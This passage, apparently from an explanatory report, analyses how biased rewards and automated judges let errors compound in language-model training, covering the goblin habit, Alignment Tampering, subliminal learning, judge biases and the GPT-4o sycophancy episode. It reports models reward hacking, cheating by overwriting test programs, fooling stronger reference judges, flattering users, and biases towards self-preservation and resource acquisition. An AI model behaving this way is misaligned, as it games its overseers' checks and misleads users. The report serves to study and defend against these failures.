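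If a policy can give only three responses, one of each kind, the condition reduces to q > 50%, and training increases the share of whichever accepted response is already more common. A real policy uses shared parameters to produce its responses, which changes the result. If right and wrong programs come from the same way of writing code, s_H and s_G are nearly equal, so both terms are close to zero and q hardly changes. Zhang did not measure these directions, but if they were nearly equal, the condition predicts the flat share.

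### What an initial error rate predicts

An error rate measured before training is useful when the policy can't exploit the errors. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from each untrained model and, among the programs that passed the original tests, recorded how many failed the extra ones. The problems with the highest failure rates were largely the ones on which training later rewarded wrong programs, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 0.81 across the three models. Overall accuracy is also a rough guide to whether a judge will improve a policy. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which judges at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before training, while judges at least 92% accurate improved it.

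The initial rate of an exploitable error is a poor guide to its later rate, because it is an average over responses that the policy will soon stop writing. With the tolerance for nearly correct answers, the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. Judges tend to err by accepting too much, and a policy can learn to produce responses that they accept without good reason. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten runs against a judge with yes-or-no verdicts collapsed. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so no measurement of the judge before training could have predicted which ones would collapse.

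A developer could learn more by measuring how often the starting policy produces a trigger and how the trigger relates to correctness. To do this, the developer would need to know the trigger already and have correct labels for a sample of responses. They would also need to repeat the measurements during training, since both quantities change as the policy does.

The evidence for this is narrow. Egashira and colleagues got similar results with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but always on the same arithmetic task. The studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey rely heavily on mathematics and Qwen models, and few train models above 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks.

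Model families may also differ in which errors they tolerate. Researchers fine-tuned six models on data that included a few examples of cheating, then trained them with a test program that the models could overwrite. Only two took up cheating, both of them Qwen models. Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all, although it copes worse than Qwen2.5-7B with random flips.

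## How a bias spreads to other prompts and later models

A policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on a biased reward can also change its answers to prompts outside that training. If another model is then trained on those answers, it can pick up the bias before its own reinforcement learning begins.

### OpenAI's goblins

The clearest case from a production model is ChatGPT's overuse of the words "goblin" and "gremlin." In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI investigated complaints that ChatGPT was overly familiar with users. A safety researcher had noticed both words a few times in its answers and asked the investigators to check them too. ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the launch and "gremlin" 52% more often, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

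The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they clustered in responses from Nerdy, a personality users could select whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The playful instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit. It compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with these words. The outputs were not edited to differ only in one word, as they would be in a paired test, so the reward may partly have favoured a playful style that often came with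 creatures. OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions. Yet during training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The ideal KL-penalised policy would not behave this way, but shared parameters could explain it simply. If an update raises the log-odds of a rare word by the same amount on all prompts, it multiplies the word's frequency by about the same factor on all of them. For example, a word that appears in one Nerdy answer in 100 and one other answer in 8,000 could double in frequency in both.

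The habit also appeared in the next model. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5's training had started before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex. The instruction, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans mentions of creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

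OpenAI measured the clustering, the reward's preference, the parallel increase and the creature words in the fine-tuning data, and inferred from them that the habit had spread from Nerdy training to other prompts. The inference is fairly strong because OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and rewarded the personality in only one.

The explanation for GPT-5.5 is less certain. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs contain the tic, developers reuse some of those outputs for fine-tuning, and the next model produces the tic more readily. OpenAI would have to train a second GPT-5.5 without the creature examples to test this, and it doesn't report having done so. It also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning still included the Nerdy reward, which could have made the tic more frequent without any reused text.

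### From rewarded biases to unrewarded ones

The goblin habit spread to new prompts but stayed much the same. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, tested whether rewarding a model for exploiting some biases leads it to exploit others. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations or for unnecessary decimal places. They then sampled several answers to each prompt, counted how many of the biases each answer exploited, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the two answers with the highest counts over the two with the lowest.

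The researchers excluded five biases from the DPO stage by removing every example relevant to any of them. After training, the model exploited those five more often too. Fine-tuning on only the high-scoring answers generalised less well.

The artificial set-up matters for this result, because the documents had already described the held-out biases and the model could therefore associate them with the ones that DPO rewarded. A policy that learns from an ordinary reward model to write longer answers has not been trained on such documents, and this experiment gives no reason to expect that it would also start adding emojis.

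### The gain per round

Whether a habit keeps growing from model to model depends on how much of it each round of training passes on. Let b be the excess frequency of a habit, in percentage points above the level that the designers intended. A simple recursion describes how it changes from round t to the next:

b(t+1) = g × b(t) + u

Each round multiplies the existing excess by the gain g, and the round's own biased scores add an amount u. If u is zero, the excess fades when g is below 1 and grows when g is above 1. At g = 0.8 the excess halves in about three rounds, and at g = 1.2 it doubles in about four.

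The gain matters even more if every round adds the same small bias. In the table, the excess starts at zero and each round adds 0.1 percentage points.

| Gain g | Excess after 10 rounds | Excess after 20 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.9 | 0.7 points | 0.9 points | 1 point |
| 1.0 | 1 point | 2 points | keeps growing |
| 1.2 | 2.6 points | 18.7 points | keeps growing |

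If the gain g is below 1, the excess settles at u / (1 − g). If g is 1 or more, the excess grows until the habit is so common that the recursion no longer applies, since no frequency can exceed 100%. An increase over several models therefore doesn't prove that the gain is above 1. The goblin habit could have grown because each round enlarged it, or because successive rounds used the same biased reward and little of the earlier excess faded.

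In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring g. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call bliss. They trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before. GPT-4o-mini rated the trait in each model from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth round or later as amplification.

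When each round trained a fresh copy of the initial model on text from the previous round's model, traits mostly persisted or faded, which implies a gain of about 1 or less. In the experiments with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials amplified a trait. Amplification was also rare in the experiments with chat responses, and it did not recur reliably. When the researchers reran one case for superstitious optimism and one for sycophancy ten times each with new random seeds, none of the runs amplified superstitious optimism and five amplified sycophancy. Amplification in these experiments usually made the text less coherent, and one model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

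Traits grew reliably only under repeated DPO. In each round, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, and training continued from the latest model's parameters. The trait often grew to an extreme, while the responses stayed fairly coherent. When each round instead restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared. It remained in only one configuration, where it stopped after the second round.

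Restarting probably lowers the gain because a fresh model learns the habit only from the examples it sees, and it tends to pick up only part of it. A model that continues from its predecessor's parameters starts with the whole excess, so its gain is close to 1 before any new labels add to it.

In the DPO experiments, the labels always favour the newest model, so the push is steady by design. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that real users may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme. They also used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so their results don't give a value of g for a commercial model.

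*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), however, cites a proof that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's initial biases if its learning approximates Bayesian inference. More data per round slows this process but does not stop it. The proof may be compatible with the result from Roe and colleagues, who implanted the trait they studied. In the theory, successive models drift towards what they were already inclined to produce, so a native bias grows while an implanted trait may fade.

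### Better answers that carry a bias

Preference labels can strengthen a model's habit even when no rater likes it, if the model's better answers have the habit and its worse answers do not. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built such a model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor answer that did not.

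They then sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best with the worst. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.2% of the pairs, while only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. Human raters' choices showed a similar imbalance, 36.1% to 1.3%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so a preference for the word itself doesn't explain the imbalance in its rankings.

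A label records which answer won but not why, so the reward model learned to favour the word along with the quality. On 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer containing "AI" higher in 76.9% of cases, with an average gap of 0.61 points. Under exponential reweighting at λ = 0.1, a uniform gap of that size would multiply the odds of an answer containing "AI" by nearly 450. Both DPO and PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the share of responses that mentioned AI from 19.4% to 100%.

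Hahm and colleagues also built models with nine other biases. Three were forms of propaganda (sexism, populism and militarism), and three promoted a brand (Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike). The last three were goals that would help an AI system pursue almost any other goal (preserving itself, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning). They tested these nine biases only with best-of-N sampling, which made all of them more common.

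Replacing the biased reward model did not solve the problem. Four independent reward models preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar, but best-of-N sampling with them still selected more answers containing the word, because those answers were better. Choosing the best of 16 raised the share of biased answers from 11.0% to 33.2% when they were only slightly better than unbiased ones, but did not raise it when the two were about equally good.

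Hahm and colleagues engineered the link between quality and bias, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training. Their test on two models without the engineered flaw is better evidence of how a bias might reach later models. They trained reward models on the biased preference data, then used them to train the two models. The share of responses mentioning AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. These increases are much smaller than in the flawed model, but large enough to matter over several rounds. In a further test with best-of-N sampling, the bias grew even when biased pairs made up only 5% of an otherwise ordinary preference dataset.

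Over five rounds, the researchers added newly labelled preference pairs from the best policy so far, retrained the reward model and restarted the policy from its initial version. By the fifth round, the bias grew much more slowly. Nearly all the new answers mentioned AI, so the new labels could not favour answers that did. However, response quality also improved more slowly.

### Values inherited from the base model

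A reward model has biases before it is trained on any preference labels, because developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while Gemma-based ones did the same for words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

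To see how much preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained reward models from both base models on the same data. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Mitigating it took about 100,000 preference pairs or more, compared with the 66,000 in DeepSeek's helpfulness data. Even 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma. Another group's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve more of the base model.

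These tests used one-word answers, where a preference for "freedom" over "love" can decide the ranking. The same preference may hardly matter in a long response. The finding still suggests another way for a habit to return. If a developer builds each new reward model on the latest policy, the new reward model might reward that policy's habits. That would raise g, but the researchers compared families of models and did not test this.

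### Traits without visible traces

OpenAI could search for "goblin" because the habit consisted of particular words. But some traits can pass from one model to another through data that never mentions them, an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned only on those numbers then named cats as its favourite animal more often. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes acquire a preference similar to the teacher's instead of the same one.

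Subliminal learning also depends heavily on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. The rank of these matrices limits how complex the change to the model can be. In one test, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% at rank 32 but 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. Even at rank 32, the rate fell to 12.9% when they left out the system prompt used in training. The title may be too strong, since Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

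A judge can pass on a trait without writing any training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* by Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), a neutral student wrote number sequences and a judge told to love an animal chose between them. Training on these choices moved the student's preferences towards that animal, though the effect was weak for one of the three animals tested. A second round strengthened the effect in some cases. But the researchers subtracted a neutral version of the judge's score before each choice, which isolates the trait much better than ordinary grading would.

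*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) removed that advantage by using the judge's full score as the reward in GRPO. Each judge was a copy of the student with an added preference for one animal, and the students wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The preference passed to the student in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and animals. The effects were tiny. A typical effect was a difference of about 7% in the relative probability of two animal names between students trained under different judges. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when they instead used judges from another model family.

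This route probably adds little to the gain for most habits, but it limits what filtering can achieve. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested several ways of removing the examples or tokens responsible. The most effective one identified tokens on which teachers with different traits would disagree, so it requires alternative versions of the teacher. A developer who doesn't know the trait is unlikely to have them.

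### Models that supply their own rewards

A bias can reinforce itself within a single training run if the policy generates its own rewards. One method takes a vote, treating the most common answer in a group as correct. Suppose 10 of 16 answers give the same wrong result and 3 are right. The vote rewards the 10 and rejects the 3, so 13 of the 16 rewards are wrong. Training then makes the wrong result more common, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. If the right answer is the most common, the same process reinforces it.

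Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, found that errors in such rewards accumulated during training and shifted towards false positives. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
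| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Language-model judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Ensemble of two policies | 37.5% | 52.8% |

The majority vote raised average accuracy, but Shao and colleagues found that random rewards also raised this model's scores, so the votes may account for only part of the gain. The last column is more informative because it shows that the model solved fewer problems in eight attempts after training on its own votes, as one would expect if training had made some of its wrong answers more likely.

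Tan and colleagues trained two policies on different questions and pooled their answers, so a mistake that only one policy made received less credit. They also adjusted the rewards and selected answers based on how much the policies agreed. This ensemble nearly matched the answer key, but pooling can't correct a mistake that both policies make.

### What lowers the gain

For a model that restarts in every round and learns by imitation, the gain is roughly a product:

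g ≈ f × k × s × c

Here f is the share of the training examples that the previous model wrote, and k is the share of examples with the habit that survive filtering. The habit becomes more common by a factor of s when developers select the highest-scoring outputs for reuse, and c measures how faithfully the new model copies its training examples. The formula assumes that the habit is rare and that the examples the previous model didn't write have no excess of it.

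If selection makes the habit 1.5 times as common and the new model copies it exactly, the gain is 0.75 when half of the training data is model-written and 1.2 when 80% is. A filter that catches half of the affected examples lowers the second figure to 0.6. Adding fresh human text also lowers the gain, even if nobody knows about the habit. Roe and colleagues cite earlier work in which mixing in real data prevented model collapse, the general loss of quality and diversity under repeated self-training.

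These measures do less for a model that continues from its predecessor's parameters. Filtering alone only stops the training data from adding to the habit, though training on clean data may gradually weaken it. To lower the gain further, developers have to restart from an earlier model or identify the habit and train against it. OpenAI first measured the goblin mentions in November 2025 but did not filter them out of its training data until after it launched GPT-5.4.

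## How automated evaluations let small errors accumulate

Like rewards, evaluation scores can change a model, because developers use them to decide which data to keep, which training settings to reuse and which checkpoint (a saved version of the model from one point in training) to release. Evaluations don't adjust the model's parameters, but each decision based on them selects among models, much as best-of-N sampling selects among responses. Noise in the scores makes the selected model look better than it is, and adding test items reduces this effect. A biased grader can make developers select the wrong model, however many items the test has.

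### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 50%. A score on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the top-scoring checkpoint appears about 4 percentage points better than it is.

In practice the checkpoints usually answer the same 500 questions, which reduces the overstatement. An easy set of questions raises all 20 scores together, so only the remaining differences determine which checkpoint scores highest. If each pair of checkpoints is both right or both wrong on 90% of the questions, their scores have a correlation of 0.8. The expected overstatement is then 4.2 × √(1 − 0.8), or about 1.9 points.

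When the checkpoints are equally good, the choice does no harm beyond the inflated score, which a fresh set of questions corrects. When they differ, noise can also lead to choosing the worse one. If one checkpoint is truly a point better than another and they agree on 90% of the questions, the worse one still wins about a quarter of the time. These mistakes reduce quality somewhat, but they have no common direction, so they partly cancel over many decisions. They cancel less when the same questions are reused, because a checkpoint that happens to do well on those questions keeps its advantage in every later comparison.

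Gupta and Joshi advise researchers to report the final checkpoint alongside the best one, with several random seeds or a measure of variance. Researchers who commit in advance to reporting the final checkpoint avoid inflating its score by picking the best one.

### A judge that favours one model's style

Now suppose that model A answers 50% of questions correctly and model B 48%. A judge accepts 95% of the right answers from either model. It also accepts 10% of A's wrong answers and 16% of B's, because it favours B's style. The expected scores are

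A: 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 52.5%

B: 0.48 × 0.95 + 0.52 × 0.16 = 53.9%

and the worse model wins. Had the judge accepted 10% of the wrong answers from both, A would have led by 52.5% to 50.8%. Error rates that are the same for both models only multiply the true difference by J, here 0.85, and leave the order intact. But a difference of 3.3 points between the two false-positive rates is enough to wipe out A's lead.

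Adding questions makes the wrong choice more likely. If the two scores are independent, B gets the higher score about 67% of the time with 500 questions, 92% with 5,000, and practically always with 50,000.

The same bias can also affect a long series of decisions. Suppose developers use a judge to make 20 choices, each between two equally accurate variants, one of which has the favoured style. An unbiased judge would pick that variant about ten times. A judge with the error rates above would pick it about 17 times with 500 questions per choice, and nearly every time with 5,000. If each choice becomes the starting point for the next, the style accumulates even though no variant was ever rewarded for it. Developers can correct the scores statistically if they have trusted labels for some of the answers, but they first have to suspect that the judge is biased.

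### Position, length and tone

When a judge compares two answers, their order can change its verdict. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 judges the same pairs in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for one position was from 50%. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts, the gap ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B. Yet Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so a developer who checked only repeatability would have rated it highly.

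The newest judges do better on this test. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs and counted how many verdicts changed. They then subtracted the changes that occurred when they resent the same prompt. The remainder was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for each of five judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024.

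Low position bias on one task does not guarantee low bias on another. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points away from an even 50% split between positions. But when it compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first in both orders for only one. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of pairs in a dataset of long texts when the order was swapped.

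Position bias is the easiest bias to neutralise. If developers randomise the order of the answers, it favours neither model and only weakens the comparison, as random errors do. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes it. Reordering doesn't help with biases related to length, tone or authorship, because those are properties of the answers.

Recent measurements of length bias differ even in its direction. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, though they warn against generalising beyond their one rubric. Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers, and all five judges from 2026 penalised the padding. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, when judges named a winner in pairs that human annotators had rated as ties, they chose the longer answer 68.7% of the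 time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. On the Bradley–Terry scale, 68.7% corresponds to a gap of 0.79, over six times the length gap of 0.12.

These results are compatible. A preference that decides only close cases has little effect on a correlation over all pairs, and a penalty for padding can offset a reward for detail. The direction of the bias also varies between reward models. In the maths test by Fein and colleagues, the older model favoured verbose correct answers, while the newer ones penalised them. The penalty for padding may also be partly justified, because in the pairs that Lukassen and colleagues padded, both answers were meant to be correct and to differ only in clarity and coherence. Padding could therefore make the clearer answer the worse one.

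An emotional tone or an invented citation still sways judges from 2026 about as much as it swayed older ones. Some of the other biases return in cheaper judges called typed decision models, which output a probability for each possible verdict and write no text. In the same tests, they cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the judges from 2026. All eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested had a position bias, and five tended to follow a claimed majority opinion, a bias that none of the five newer language-model judges showed.

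Counting changed verdicts can miss part of the effect. For several kinds of cue, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts without changing its verdict. These shifts are harmless if a developer uses only the verdicts, but a reward based on the probability would pass them on to the policy.

### Judges that grade their own answers

Developers often grade a new model with a judge from the same family, so they need to know whether judges favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured this on tasks where a program can check each criterion. It calculated how often a judge marked failed criteria as passed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models.

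On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the ratio was above 1 for most of the 12 judges and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so even a ratio of 20 can correspond to a low error rate. On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the effect was significant for only two judges. On HealthBench, whose criteria are more subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Both Llama judges, however, were harsher on their own answers than on other models' answers.

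A model can accept its own faulty program without favoring its own work, because it may misunderstand the problem when writing the program and again when judging it. To separate this explanation from self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior and replaced that answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one.

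On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 33.5% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers a chance 7.6 points higher, so its apparent self-preference was difficulty judging hard questions. Qwen2.5-32B still favoured its own answers on a test of general helpfulness after this effect was accounted for, but by 11.9 points instead of 22.3. About half of the findings from four earlier studies that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced remained statistically significant.

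The distinction matters less to a developer choosing between models. When a model judges its own answers, it judges poorly on the same questions it answers poorly, so it accepts more of its own mistakes than of a rival's. Whatever the cause, the two models then have different false-positive rates, as in the example of A and B.

Author labels can also bias a judge's scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models make selections instead of writing text, so that style couldn't reveal the author. Without labels, the judges no longer favoured their own selections. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Hiding the author is a simple precaution, but a judge may still recognise the writing style.

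### Errors that judges share

Many developers use several judges and take a majority vote, which helps only if the judges err on different items. The Kish formula for raters who err together applies here as well: k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on language inference, which includes deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

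The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. More judges would hardly have helped, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges.

Better judges share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench.

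| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, yet they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker open models doubled the value of the panel of six leading models, but the majority vote of the three strongest judges alone was still the most accurate.

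Mistakes in the benchmark may account for some of this correlation. When a reference label is wrong, the judges that answer correctly are all marked wrong together. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the judges otherwise erred independently on 5% of pairs, the measured correlation would be about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among a panel of weaker judges, but those judges make many more errors, so a few bad labels affect their correlation less.

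When judges share errors, results also look more certain than they are. In samples of 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench, a test that counted each of ten judges' votes as a separate observation found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

Judges with different designs can also share weaknesses. Lukassen and colleagues found that irrelevant cues changed the verdicts of typed decision models and ordinary judges on largely the same prompts.

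The danger is greatest when one judge supplies the rewards and another is supposed to catch the resulting errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger reference judge. The policies reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that language models grade. The evaluation then shows an improvement, so nothing prompts the developer to correct the shift in the policies' behavior.

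### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Human feedback can leave the same gap between training and evaluation. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

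OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it normally tests many small training adjustments separately, combines them into one model and evaluates that model before launch. The GPT‑4o update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses.

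The combined model generally did well in offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of prompts, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of OpenAI's launch evaluations measured sycophancy either. The company gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

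The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured something close to what the new reward favoured. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users tend to approve of flattery, the reward and the test both favour a flattering model, just as two judges with correlated errors make the same mistakes. A larger A/B test would have measured the same approval more precisely.

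Even developers who measure sycophancy can miss an increase if they test adjustments one at a time. Suppose a model is sycophantic on 10% of 500 test prompts, and each of five adjustments adds one percentage point. With independent samples, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2 points, so each adjustment's effect goes unnoticed. Together, the five adjustments add 5 points, which a test of the combined model would probably detect. OpenAI tested its combined model but did not measure sycophancy.

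The episode shows that a model can pass its offline evaluations and please users in a trial, yet have a fault serious enough for its developer to withdraw it within days. It is weaker evidence that several small changes added up. OpenAI's early assessment is that each change may have contributed, and that together they weakened the primary reward signal. It does not report retraining the model with one change left out. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so the return to normal behaviour can't show which mattered. Neither post gives the weight of the new reward or a rate of sycophancy before and after the update. The ratings alone might have caused most of the shift. OpenAI saw some cases in which memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect.

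OpenAI then said that in its launch reviews it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, improve its offline and A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Sycophancy evaluations can only catch a bias that OpenAI already knows about. To catch biases nobody has identified yet, the reviews still depend on people noticing something odd while using the model, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins later that year.

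## Small shifts over many conversations and long tasks

A bias can still have effects after training, because people keep using the model. How much those effects add up depends on how many answers the model gives, how long each task is, and how often the same person encounters the bias.

### Volume

Changing one answer in a thousand changes a million answers in a billion. If those changes push in random directions, they mostly cancel, as random label errors do, and the net shift is about 1,000 answers instead of the million it would be if they all pushed the same way. Either shift has less effect if users ignore most of what they read.

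With ten times as many users, there are ten times as many changed answers, but on average still only one in 1,000 of each user's answers is changed. The total is the right measure for separate harms, such as people taking wrong doses. A billion answers would include a million changed ones, and if one in 1,000 of those led someone to take a wrong dose, there would be 1,000 such mistakes. For a shared quantity such as average opinion, the shift per person matters instead, and adding users doesn't make it larger.

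### Errors over many steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the number of steps H that a model completes without error at a success rate of s, if its accuracy per step is p:

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing a run without an error falls below half at 69 steps. A bias that raised the error rate from 1% to 1.1% would reduce this to 63 steps.

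The formula assumes that errors are independent and that any error ruins the task, but real errors can cluster. If 1% of steps are still wrong but the errors come in runs of ten, only about 10% of 100-step tasks contain an error.

Models can also repair their mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models runs in which an error enters and the agent then either recovers or eventually fails. Suppose an error has a 3% chance of entering a clean run at each step and, while it remains, a 5% chance per step of causing failure. If the agent never repairs errors, 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, 64% survive, and with a 50% chance, 77% do. A bias that made a model less likely to check its work could therefore cause more runs to fail without adding any new errors.

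### When errors grow with the square of the length

In imitation learning, a model learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the classical result that a model erring with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps.

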